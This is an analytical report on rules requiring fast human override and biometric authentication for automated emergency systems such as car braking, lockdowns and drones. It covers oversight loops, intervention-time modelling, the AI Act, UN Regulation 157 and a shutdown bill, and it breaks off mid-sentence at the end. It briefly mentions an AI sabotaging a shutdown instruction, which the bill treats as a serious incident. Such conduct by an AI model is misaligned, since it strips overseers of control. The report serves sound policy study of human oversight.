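# Sub-second human intervention and biometric authentication in automated emergency response systems

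## What would a sub-second human intervention rule require?

An automated emergency response system detects a dangerous event and starts a protective action, or sends responders, without waiting for a person. Such systems brake cars, pull fighter jets away from the ground, launch drones and, in earthquake early warning, slow trains before the shaking arrives. *Emergency Response Automation (ERA) as a Safety-Critical System* (Liu, Chu and Feng, 2026), a preprint that reviews 198 studies, divides the work into four layers: perception and monitoring, data and decision-making, automated response and control, and feedback and learning. Much of what is called AI in emergency management does not include automated response. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by European science academies for the European Commission, lists forecasting, damage assessment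 and decision support among the main uses, and in these a person usually still takes the action.

Once software can act, someone has to be able to correct its mistakes. One proposed rule, which is not in force, would write two requirements into a technical standard. A human operator would have to be able to override the system in under a second. An override is a command that stops, reverses or replaces the system's action. The operator would also have to pass biometric authentication, which confirms a claimed identity from a bodily trait such as a fingerprint or a face. Whether anyone could comply depends on what "in under a second" measures, and the phrase has at least four meanings.

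### Systems of very different speed

Automatic emergency braking detects an obstacle by radar or camera and brakes within fractions of a second if the driver has not. The US Air Force's F-16s have a similar system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, Auto GCAS takes control from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Hobbs and Li (2023) report in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* that it has saved 13 pilots in 12 aircraft since 2014. Because pilots turn off systems that interfere too often, its designers set it to act only after the point at which a pilot would normally have manoeuvred.

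The response takes longer when software reports a gun in camera footage. The software alerts security staff or police, and officers travel to the site. If the alert is false, as it was in Baltimore County, Maryland, in 2025, when police handcuffed a student, the harm comes minutes after the mistake. But a detection can also trigger a lockdown, and electronic locks close almost at once.

Dispatch triage, the sorting of alarms by urgency, is often not fully automated. The security trade magazine SDM describes crash notification services in which a car automatically reports a collision. In these services, a trained operator checks the data and whether anyone at the scene confirms the need for help before alerting emergency services.

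A senior officer told Khaleej Times that Dubai Police drones can fly to a scene "automatically" and "without direct intervention" if no camera covers the place (*Dubai Police drones can reach emergency scenes before patrols*, 2026). The force's average response time for the most critical incidents in 2025 was two minutes and 27 seconds. On that scale, an operator loses little by taking ten seconds to recall a drone, but ten seconds is far too long when a car has just braked hard for a shadow.

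### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers classify these systems by the person's role in the decision loop. With a human in the loop, the system does not act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, it acts independently, perhaps after some initial guidance. According to Hobbs and Li, approval suits discrete actions with long intervals between decisions, supervision suits cases where human decisions may be too slow, and independence may suit cases where regular communication with an operator is impossible.

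The crash notification service keeps its operator in the loop. A single product can also mix arrangements. *Lockdown Procedures and AI*, a page from the security vendor Ambient.ai, proposes letting software respond on its own, under supervision, when a door is left open, but requiring a person's authorisation before a weapon detection locks a whole building.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" have no settled definitions, however. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, count a user as in the loop if that user has complete control to start or stop the automation, and as on the loop if the user controls only its planning. Hobbs and Li class a supervisor who has only a stop button as on the loop, but that supervisor also has part of the control that Cowen and Williams require for being in the loop, since they can stop the automation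 but not start it. A standard that required only "a human in the loop" would leave unclear what control the human must have.

A sub-second override is mainly relevant to the on-the-loop arrangement. If the system waits for approval, an operator can prevent a wrong action by withholding it, and speed matters only for the people who need help. If nobody is watching, nobody can give the command. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) give the fuel injector pump as an example of automation too fast for human oversight; engineers control it through limits that they define beforehand and enforce in the machine. Manheim and Homewood also warn that a person who only confirms a predetermined decision can add no more than a "veneer of human oversight" to a process that is effectively automatic.

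### Stopping, reversing and redirecting

An override can stop an action, as when a driver releases brakes that the car has applied; reverse one, as when a guard unlocks the doors after a false alarm; or redirect the system, as when a controller sends an airborne drone to a different address. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of a draft European standard on human oversight, has separate clauses on disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and moving the system to a safe state.

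A safe state is a condition in which the system can wait without causing harm. A valve may be safe when closed, and a machine tool when de-energised. A stop command alone is not always enough, because an aircraft cannot stop in flight and a car that stops in a fast lane creates a new danger.

An automated system can change its surroundings in ways that nobody can reverse, according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the two main international standards bodies. For example, a dispatcher can recall a patrol car within a second of sending it, but can't undo what the officers do after they arrive. A fast override of such an action is useful only before the irreversible part begins.

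### From hazard to effect

Between a dangerous event and a successful override lies a chain of eight steps, each of which takes time:

1. Detection: sensors and software register a hazard, or something that resembles one.
2. Display: the system presents the alarm, or the action it is taking, to the operator.
3. Noticing: the operator sees, hears or feels it.
4. Deciding: the operator judges whether the system's action is right.
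5. Authenticating: the operator proves who they are.
6. Acting: the operator presses a button, moves a lever or speaks a command.
7. Transmission: the command travels to the machine by wire or radio.
8. Actuation: a brake, valve, lock or motor moves, and the action changes.

Authentication is the one step that the proposed rule itself may add. *Biometric Authentication Technologies for First Responders*, an explainer from the engineering association IEEE, recommends biometrics because passwords and keycards can slow a response. That supports biometrics over other checks, but an operator who needs no check at the moment of override is faster still.

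A rule with a time limit has to define the event that ends the measured interval as carefully as the one that starts it. ISO/IEC distinguish the transfer of control, in which a person takes over the switches or functions that command a system, from the use of those controls. An operator could gain control in half a second and not yet have slowed anything down. ISO/IEC also divide a change of state into a launching phase, in which the system begins its internal operations, and an adaptation phase that sometimes follows, in which it settles into the new state. For example, a train's brakes may engage promptly after a command, but the train may still travel hundreds of metres before it stops.

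Whether the chain is short enough depends on how much time the situation allows. Sherry and Bashatah, in *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, set two quantities side by side. The available time window runs from the first sign of a hazard to the moment when harm can no longer be prevented. The time on procedure is what person and machine together need to notice the hazard, decide, act and take effect; they compute it as detection time plus reaction time plus machine response time. Intervention works only if

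time on procedure + ε < available time window,

where ε is a safety margin. Both quantities vary from one occasion to the next, even for the same operator and the same procedure. Sherry and Bashatah therefore propose to measure how often the procedure finishes too late, and to accept a design only if that happens in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

Sometimes no procedure can prevent an accident. In one study of vehicle accidents, three of ten rear-end collisions involved a driver who carried out the procedure wrongly or needed to brake harder. In the other seven, the vehicle was going too fast or the hazard appeared too late for intervention to prevent the crash.

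An override is usually needed to prevent harm from the system's own mistake rather than from the original emergency. The window for intervention then runs from when the system wrongly begins to act until that action causes harm. A false gun alert can therefore leave minutes for correction, while a false braking manoeuvre can leave almost no time, even if the software takes equally long to produce either.

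### Four meanings of "sub-second"

A sub-second human intervention rule could require the system to carry out an operator's command within a second of receiving it. It could instead require the operator to respond within a second of the alarm. It could also set a one-second veto window, which is a delay before an automated action during which a person can cancel it. Or it could limit the total time from the first sign of the hazard to the effect of the override.

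Suppose an autopilot develops a fault in cruise and an alarm sounds immediately. Once the pilot recognises the problem, pressing the disconnect button takes half a second, and the autopilot disengages 0.2 seconds later. US certification guidance, as Sherry and Bashatah reproduce it, assumes that recognition takes three seconds in climb, cruise, descent and holding, which would bring the total to 3.7 seconds.

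| Meaning of "under a second" | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine response | Pilot presses the button | Autopilot disengages | 0.2 s: passes |
| Human reaction | Alarm sounds | Pilot presses the button | 3.5 s: fails |
| One-second veto window | System announces an action | System acts unless the pilot cancels | Pilot is 2.5 s too late |
| Whole chain | Fault appears | Autopilot disengages | 3.7 s: fails |

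Although the machine in this example responds almost at once, the intervention takes nearly four seconds, not counting the aircraft's recovery. An instant autopilot disconnect would only reduce the total to 3.5 seconds. Under the whole-chain meaning, a more alert pilot would still miss the limit in manoeuvring flight and on approach, because the same guidance assumes one second for recognition, which uses up the entire allowance before the hand has moved. It assumes no delay only for the final phase of landing, for example below 80 feet, when the pilot is already watching for trouble with full attention. These assumptions are for flight tests, in which the pilot knows which fault is coming, and Sherry and Bashatah doubt that they hold for a crew on a routine flight.

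The four meanings also make different people responsible for meeting the rule. An engineer can build a machine that responds in 0.2 seconds and prove it on a test bench. A designer can comply with a one-second veto window by programming a one-second pause, even if no operator has ever managed to use it. An employer can improve human reaction time only by selecting, training and positioning people. A manufacturer could therefore claim compliance based on the machine's response time alone, while the public took the rule to mean that a person can prevent the harm.

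### Ceilings and floors

A time limit can also be either a maximum or a minimum. A maximum intervention time guards against slow machinery by requiring that an intervention be possible, or take effect, within a stated time. A minimum decision time gives a person at least a stated time before an action goes ahead, so that it doesn't happen before anyone has had time to decide.

ARI, a US advocacy group on AI policy, discusses a "five-second floor" for American military systems and raises the objection that an adversary whose weapons engage at machine speed would gain an advantage. Delay is also harmful in civilian emergencies when the delayed action was right. For example, a car that waits five seconds for its driver to decide will already have hit the obstacle.

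A standard can include both kinds of limit without contradiction. For example, it could require a lockdown system to give a guard at least ten seconds to look at the video, and then to carry out the guard's command within one second. The phrase "one-second veto window" is ambiguous without "at least" or "at most".

### Whether such a standard exists

The searches found no published standard that combines a sub-second override with biometric authentication. They covered the open web, with one query aimed at IEEE, and documents from ISO/IEC and the European standards body CEN. They did not cover IEEE 7009 on fail-safe design, ISO/IEC 42105 on human oversight, International Telecommunication Union recommendations or Chinese national standards, any of which could contain such a rule.

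The closest documents treat authentication and response time separately and in looser terms. The ISO/IEC specification defines a controller as an "authorized human or another external agent", but the definition gives no method for proving that authority. Its introduction describes a good transfer of control as one that occurs within "reasonable time". A white paper on human decision-making in military AI came from an IEEE working group that had no active standards or projects, according to a November 2024 copy of the group's page at IEEE SA, IEEE's standards arm.

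The European draft, which DIN opened for public comment until 7 October 2026, comes closest to addressing reaction time. It has one clause headed "Reaction timeframe" and another headed "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". The second heading suggests that the draft covers systems too fast for anyone to intervene.

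## Why would a standard put a number on intervention time, and how could the number be derived?

The main argument for writing a number into a standard is that an inspector can measure a time. Laws and policies on AI usually call for human oversight that is "effective" or "appropriate", and an inspector can't tell from either word what to measure. The argument applies to both a maximum intervention time and a minimum decision time.

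### What an inspector can check

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to test compliance with the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that the system has a stop button and that its operator has been adequately trained and warned about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. This takes few resources, but a site can pass every item even if its operator would press the button too late. The list also has no natural end, since an auditor could add items about the operator's skills or the maximum time on watch.

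The alternative is an experiment in which operators watch the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override the right decisions. An experiment can show that oversight works, but it requires specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and the result may not hold at another site. It is also unclear how often to repeat the experiment, for example after a software update or a change of staff. Some requirements, such as that operators understand a system's limitations, are hard to test by either method. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if a company justifies it only afterwards.

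They don't propose a time limit, but time is one part of oversight that both methods can measure. An auditor can measure on a test bench how long the machine takes to carry out a command, and a trial with staged faults can measure how long operators take to give one. Neither measurement shows whether the intervention was right, so an operator who cancelled every alarm within a second, including the real ones, would pass.

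The other reason to set a number is that an override without one may be unusable in practice. US military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of autonomous weapons, and ARI objects that an operator can satisfy this by authorising a recommendation after only scanning it. A civilian standard that required an override but set no time for it would have the same gap, because a lockdown system could comply with a cancel button hidden behind three menus.

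### Deriving the number from the hazard

A committee could choose one second simply because it sounds fast. Sherry and Bashatah use their comparison of the available time window with the time on procedure to derive the requirement from the hazard instead. Their method has four steps:

1. List the hazards in which an operator would have to intervene.
2. For each hazard, estimate the shortest, most likely and longest available time window.
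3. For each hazard, test over a range of scenarios whether the operator can finish in time.
4. Approve the design for that hazard only if the share of late finishes is below the 0.1% limit.

Because approval goes hazard by hazard, the same control room could pass for a slow gas leak and fail for a fire.

Estimating the time on procedure is the hard part. Bashatah, Sherry and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Standard Operating Procedures (SOPs) Using Model-Based Systems Engineering Diagrams*, break a procedure into single actions and identify the cue that triggers each one, such as a warning light or a colleague's call. They rate how noticeable and clear the cue is and how often the operator performs the action, then take a range of times for that combination of ratings from a database. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then repeatedly draws a random time for each action, adds up the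 times, and subtracts the total from a randomly drawn time window. The share of runs with a negative result is the probability of finishing too late. If that share is too high, the designers change the procedure or the display and run the simulation again.

The times in the database depend heavily on the cue. For a cue that is in view, stands out and matches the task, the most likely time is 0.08 seconds and the longest is 1.5 seconds, however rare the task. If the cue stands out but its label doesn't match the task, the longest time is two seconds for a task the operator does every day. For a task that comes up once a year or less, the same mismatch raises the most likely time to about two minutes and the longest to almost six. Emergency overrides are rare, so a badly worded alarm could add far more delay than a slow operator.

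Bashatah and colleagues tried the method on a normal airliner take-off, in which two pilots share nine pairs of decisions and actions. The procedure finished too late in 0.7% of runs. That rate meets the 1% threshold they used in 2021 but not the 0.1% threshold that Sherry and Bashatah later adopted. Neither work justifies its threshold.

How many late interventions to accept is a judgement about risk, and it should depend on how often people have to intervene. If a national fleet of vehicles needed 1,000 interventions a day and 0.1% were late, there would still be one late intervention a day on average. Engineers in the process industries are much more pessimistic about operators. According to the trade article *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety*, they typically credit an operator's response to an alarm with no more than a tenfold reduction in risk, unless a human reliability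 analysis supports more. They are in effect assuming that the operator fails at least one time in ten, although that figure covers every kind of failure, not only lateness.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real system. Suppose that the time on procedure has a median of 2.5 seconds and follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed, with a log standard deviation of 0.5. Most interventions then take a few seconds, but a small number take much longer. Unlike the distribution in the 2021 simulation, this one has no fixed maximum, which suits Sherry and Bashatah's remark that intervention times can have long tails, especially when the automation hands control to the operator.

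The probability of missing a window of *w* seconds is

P(late) = 1 − Φ((ln *w* − ln 2.5) / 0.5),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the value in brackets. For a ten-second window that value is 2.77, and the probability of being late is 0.28%.

| Available time window | Interventions that finish too late |
|---|---|
| 1 s | 97% |
| 3 s | 36% |
| 5 s | 8.3% |
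| 10 s | 0.28% |
| 11.7 s | 0.1% |

The average intervention in this example takes 2.8 seconds, but the window has to be about 11.7 seconds long to pass the 0.1% test, so a ten-second window fails. For a one-second window to pass with the same relative spread, the median intervention time would have to fall to about 0.21 seconds, including the time to notice, decide, authenticate and act, and the machine's own response time.

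The spread of intervention times matters as much as the median. If the log standard deviation were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the necessary window would grow from 11.7 to 21.7 seconds, even though the median would not change. A standard that limited the average intervention time would therefore protect people poorly. Claims Journal (2017) similarly argues that designers have to accommodate the whole range of times drivers take to resume control, which ran from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in one study, and not just the mean or median.

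The example also assumes that the window is always ten seconds. If ten seconds is only the median, and the window varies independently of the operator's time with a log standard deviation of 0.3, the share of late interventions roughly triples, from 0.28% to 0.87%. The second step of the method therefore requires a range of windows.

A manufacturer would struggle to prove by testing alone that fewer than 0.1% of interventions are late. To show this with 95% confidence, it would need about 3,000 staged emergencies without a single late intervention. Simulation is much cheaper, but its result depends on the assumed chance of very long delays, which a small trial estimates poorly.

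### Five seconds as a minimum

In 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a minimum rather than a maximum time. It asked the US Congress to require a human decision window of at least five seconds between an autonomous weapon's recommendation of a lethal engagement and the engagement itself. Operational commanders could waive the rule if the mission required it, but Congress would receive notice of the waiver. Human involvement would therefore be the default, and the military would have to justify removing the pause.

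ARI argues that in less than roughly three seconds people can't build even minimal situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around them, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. Understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which extra time adds less. Five seconds is in the middle of this range, and ARI describes it as a minimum that commanders can raise, for example by requiring longer pauses where there are many civilians. It also accepts that time alone is not enough, since operators need training, a display that shows the basis for a recommendation, and superiors who expect them to question it.

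ARI bases its upper bound on combat identification research, including Bryant and Smith's *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (2011). According to ARI, identification became significantly less effective when position updates arrived about ten seconds late. This does not show that a ten-second pause to think would do harm, because an operator's screen can keep updating during the pause.

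Some weapons would be exempt altogether. Active protection systems on armoured vehicles, such as Trophy and Iron Fist, destroy incoming rockets within milliseconds, and other systems intercept artillery shells within seconds of detecting them by radar. In both cases, the target is a projectile already in flight, and physics limits the time available to intercept it.

The main objection is that an adversary without such a pause could fire first. ARI replies that US forces already work with delays, because data often reach them late, and that supervisors of the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems still have a few seconds to intervene.

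This reply is only partly convincing. A compulsory pause would add to the existing delays. If Aegis and Patriot leave supervisors "low single-digit seconds", as ARI writes, a five-second minimum is probably longer than these systems now allow. ARI's better answer is that the rule is meant as a default for decisions that are not time-critical. Much then depends on who decides what is time-critical. In a fast-moving war, commanders could describe most engagements as time-critical, and waivers would become routine.

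### Whether the driving evidence carries over

There is little research on weapons operators, so ARI takes its figures of three and seven seconds from research on drivers, which it considers a close civilian analogue. It cites *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017), a laboratory experiment with 34 people, mostly young men, at an engineering university. Participants watched animated clips of motorway traffic lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was faster or slower than their own.

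Participants got no better at counting the cars after about seven seconds, or at placing them after about twelve. Their judgements of relative speed were still improving at 20 seconds. Judging speed is the part of the task closest to predicting what will happen next, and a weapons operator also needs to predict what a boat will do when it may be attacking.

None of the clips lasted five seconds, the value ARI chose, so the experiment did not test it. The evidence for three seconds as a lower limit is also thin. In a pilot with seven participants, three seconds was the shortest time after which anyone felt ready to take over, and twelve seconds was generally enough. Lu and colleagues cite more direct evidence for five seconds from a simulator study, in which few drivers handled a hazard safely with two seconds' warning and drivers did considerably better with five or eight. *Minimum time to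 situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, another simulator study, found that drivers needed at least eight seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as they did when driving themselves.

Lu and colleagues conclude that no single lead time can be recommended for all takeovers, because the time drivers need depends strongly on how complex the traffic is. They add that their figures may be too low, since the participants knew what they would have to reconstruct and had nothing else to do. The participants also had no decisions to make. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) followed up with *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, in which 32 people chose after each clip between steering left, steering right, only braking and not taking over. How well participants reconstructed the traffic had only a low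 to moderate correlation with whether they chose correctly. Even with a minimum time long enough for awareness, drivers may therefore still make many wrong decisions.

Other tasks can take more or less time than driving. The drivers in these experiments saw each scene for the first time. A naval officer may have followed a vessel for ten minutes before the software recommends an attack, so she could need less time to confirm it. But the officer in ARI's own example has to ask whether a radio signal really comes from the ship in the satellite image, and five seconds of looking won't be enough if the answer isn't on her screen.

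A security guard who checks a single frame for a gun has a task more like reading an X-ray. Lu and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists who looked at images for a quarter of a second found 70% of obvious cancers but only 30% of subtle ones. When they could look as long as they liked, they found 98% of the obvious cancers and 74% of the subtle ones. By analogy, five seconds may be ample time for a guard to judge a clear picture but too little for a blurred one.

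The driving research supports setting some minimum decision time, since people's accuracy improves over the first few seconds of looking, but it does not support using the same minimum for a weapon, a lockdown and a drone.

### One number for many hazards

The main objection to any fixed number is that hazards differ even more than tasks do. In an example from the trade article on operator interventions, an operator has two minutes after a high-temperature alarm to close a valve by hand before the process runs out of control. A one-second limit would be pointless there, and a ten-second minimum for thinking would take up little of the available time. Automatic emergency braking leaves no time for such a pause, and even a one-second maximum might be too slow, so any single number would be useless for at least one of the two cases.

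Fixed numbers also go out of date. Sherry and Bashatah trace the three-second assumption in American flight testing to a document of July 1968, when crews constantly monitored their autopilots. Modern autopilots rarely fail, so pilots may watch them less closely and take longer to notice a fault. Manufacturers have little reason to check whether this happens, because the guidance requires them to justify a recognition time formally only if it is below one second.

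A standard can address both problems by prescribing how to derive the number and leaving the value to each application. Nuclear engineers already work this way. In one analysis for a pressurised water reactor, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), engineers simulated several accidents, including a loss of coolant. For each accident, they identified the latest moment an operator could act and still meet the safety criteria, and compared it with the time the action takes. The NRC has also funded work on estimating the probability that the time required exceeds the time available, the same quantity Sherry and Bashatah use. Its criteria for whether an operator can do a task cover staffing, cues, training, equipment and access to the place of work, as well as time.

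However, a derivation is harder to inspect than a number, because an inspector would have to examine the manufacturer's assumptions as well as the result. The manufacturer would choose which hazards to list and how much variation in the times to assume, and in the worked example a modest change in the spread almost doubled the necessary window. This again raises the problem Langer and colleagues describe, that a good test of oversight takes expertise small companies often lack.

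Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt. A standard on intervention time could similarly set a default number for each class of system, and allow a different one only if the manufacturer derives it with a prescribed method and data that an inspector can see. If the derivation showed that operators would be late in more than the accepted share of cases, the manufacturer could not count the override as protection against the hazard and would need another safeguard.

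## What do existing laws and standards say about how quickly a person must be able to step in?

Existing rules on automated systems seldom require a person to act within a set number of seconds. The time limits they do contain usually set how long a machine must wait for a person, how slowly a manufacturer must assume that person will respond, or how soon a machine must raise an alarm. General AI laws require an override but don't specify how quickly a person must be able to use it.

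The table below compares an AI law and an AI bill with rules from three fields in which people already supervise fast automation. The law is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces as it stood on 27 July 2026. The bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). UN Regulation No. 157, from UNECE, the UN's regional commission for Europe, covers automated lane keeping in cars. The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), an advisory circular from the US aviation regulator, covers aircraft autopilots. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers investment firms that trade by algorithm.

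| Rule | System | Time stated | Whose time | Maximum or minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, AI Act Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | None | – | – |
| U.S. House of Representatives, AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Very large AI models | None for a shutdown; 15 days for an incident report | The company's | Maximum, for the report only |
| UNECE, Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping | 10 s before the car starts to stop by itself, except after a severe failure | The driver's | Minimum |
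| UNECE, Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping | 4 s until the warning gets stronger | The machine's | Maximum |
| UNECE, Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping | 0.35 s allowance in the formula for a car cutting in | The machine's | Maximum, in effect |
| FAA, AC 25.1329-1C | Autopilots of large aeroplanes | 1 s to recognise a sudden failure | The pilot's | Minimum, unless the manufacturer justifies less |
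| FAA, AC 25.1329-1C | Autopilots of large aeroplanes | From recognition to action: 3 s in cruise, 1 s on approach | The pilot's | Minimum, in tests |
| European Commission, Regulation 2017/589 | Trading algorithms | 5 s from event to alert | The machine's | Maximum |
| European Commission, Regulation 2017/589 | Trading algorithms | "Immediately", to cancel orders | The firm's | Maximum, without a figure |

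### The AI Act

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, but it does not specify how quickly a person must be able to intervene. The people overseeing the system must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

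A court could still read a time limit into the article. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a stop button can't do that if it takes effect after the harm. If a guard needed two minutes to release doors that had locked by mistake during a fire, it would be hard to call the oversight effective. But the article also has qualifications that help manufacturers. The overseer's powers have to be "appropriate and proportionate", and the provider only has to build oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible". The maker of a system that acts in 50 milliseconds could argue that stopping it in mid-action is neither proportionate nor feasible, and that the operator's power to switch it off beforehand is enough.

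One paragraph of Article 14 deliberately slows decisions based on remote biometric identification, in which software recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. The organisation using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If a stadium's cameras matched a face to a list of banned visitors and the software proposed locking a gate, two members of staff would have to check the match first. The paragraph sets no time in seconds, but this requirement has much the same effect as a minimum decision time. EU or national law can waive the double check for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate, so the exception may cover many of the most urgent cases.

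Several automated emergency response systems are high-risk under the Act. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes software that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or ambulances, or sets priorities among them. It also includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. These systems don't have to comply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first date applies to the uses in Annex III, and the second to AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, such as machinery.

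If European AI law ever specifies a reaction time in numbers, the figure will probably come from a technical standard. DIN's draft on human oversight has a clause on reaction timeframes. Once the Commission has formally cited a European standard, companies that follow it can presume that they comply with the Act. The subjects listed in the abstract of ISO's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) include the process and cost of transferring control and how to react to uncertainty during the transfer. Its introduction refers to a transfer within "reasonable time".

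### A shutdown bill with deadlines in days

The AI Kill Switch Act would require certain companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these powers after finding that a serious incident had occurred. Serious incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage, and any sabotage of an instruction to shut down.

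The bill sets no deadline for stopping the model. Its deadlines are for administrative steps: 15 days to report an incident, 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and five days for the Secretary to decide. The order stays in force in the meantime. After receiving an order, a company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users and confirm that it had complied, all "as soon as practicable". The strongest incentive to act quickly is the fine for defying an emergency order, which could reach $20 million a day. Because the fine is daily, it does little to encourage a company to respond in ten seconds rather than ten hours.

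A time limit could still follow, because the bill would require the department to write rules within 90 days setting out the details of the shutdown capability. The department would also have to publish voluntary standards on shutdown within 180 days.

Few makers of emergency response systems would fall under the bill directly. It covers only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and only companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. A firm that sells gun detection to schools is unlikely to meet these thresholds. But if its product ran on a covered model, an order to shut down that model would also disable the product. Under the bill, the department must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and the possible measures include switching to a backup system. A backup takes time to start, so an instant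 shutdown could leave a dispatch centre without a working system until the backup is running.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. In October the Republican Brett Guthrie also supported a kill-switch requirement, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November and that Lieu wanted it passed before the end of the current Congress. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

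### Ten seconds for a driver

UN Regulation 157 is the most detailed of these rules on how a machine hands control to a person. It has been in force since 22 January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties. It covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate by themselves at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The driver doesn't have to watch the road constantly and may use the car's own screens for other activities.

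When the system reaches its limits, it asks the driver to take over. The regulation calls this a transition demand, and the handover then proceeds as follows:

1. The car shows a visual warning and adds a sound or a vibration. It also shuts off any other activity on its screens.
2. It continues to drive. It may slow down but may not stop unless the situation requires it, for example because another car blocks the lane.
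3. After four seconds at the latest, it makes the warning stronger. If the car is moving, the driver must now also feel it.
4. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a standstill. It may not begin this until at least ten seconds after the request.

The ten seconds are a minimum decision time, and the driver doesn't have to be ready when they end. In the study that Claims Journal describes, the slowest driver needed 25.7 seconds to resume control, so some drivers would take longer than ten seconds. The regulation can allow this because the car stops if the driver doesn't respond in time, and it avoids obstacles in the meantime.

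For events that the car can foresee, such as the end of the road section on which it may drive itself, the regulation requires the request to come early enough that the car would stop before the event even if the driver never reacted. A car that holds its speed at 130 km/h while it waits ten seconds for the driver covers 361 metres. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s², the most that the regulation normally allows for this manoeuvre, takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. The car therefore has to make the request at least 524 metres before the event.

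The ten-second minimum does not apply when the system or the vehicle has a severe failure. The car may then begin to stop immediately, although it must still aim to let the driver take control safely. The driver can therefore have less than ten seconds to respond when the car is least reliable. Under the regulation, the manufacturer declares which failures count as severe.

### When the car can refuse

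A driver can override the lane keeping system at any time by steering, or by braking harder than the car does, but the regulation sets no maximum time for the override to take effect. Several of its requirements add delay. The off switch must have protection against accidental use, such as a long press, a double press or two simultaneous inputs, and the driver must be in control of the steering when the system switches off. Steering overrides the system only if it exceeds a set force for a set duration. A rule that the whole override take less than a second would be hard to combine with a long press, since holding a button for half a second would use up half the time allowed.

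The regulation also lets a driver end automated driving after a takeover request by taking hold of the wheel, but only if the car confirms from the driver's gaze or head movement that the driver is paying attention to the road. While the system is on, it must continually check that the driver can take over. It treats the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement, in the past 30 seconds. If the driver is out of the seat for more than one second, the car requests a takeover.

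These checks may use the same cameras as biometric authentication, but they establish that the driver is ready to act. The regulation doesn't require the car to identify the driver. A fingerprint check confirms identity without testing readiness, so it would accept an authorised operator who had just woken up and reject an attentive colleague whose fingerprint was not on file. For an emergency override, readiness is arguably more useful to confirm than identity.

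The regulation conflicts most with a sub-second override during an emergency manoeuvre, when the car brakes hard or swerves to avoid an imminent collision and an override would have to be fastest. It allows the car to delay switching off the automated system until the danger has passed, and to weaken or suppress the driver's input if the car detects that this input would itself cause an imminent collision.

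The regulation permits a car to delay the driver's override when it calculates that a collision is imminent. This is reasonable because a startled driver may grab the wheel and steer into the next lane, where the car may have detected a vehicle that the driver has not seen. However, when a car brakes hard for a shadow, the calculation is wrong, and only the driver, who can see that the road is empty, is in a position to correct it. The regulation doesn't separate the two cases, and it could hardly do so, because a car that could recognise the shadow wouldn't brake. The delay is optional, so a manufacturer could still let the driver cancel a false stop.

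### Fractions of a second for the car

The times below one second in Regulation 157 are mostly about the car's own driving. When a slower vehicle moves into its lane, the car has to avoid a collision if the time to collision, at the moment the other vehicle's front wheel is 0.3 metres inside the lane, is greater than

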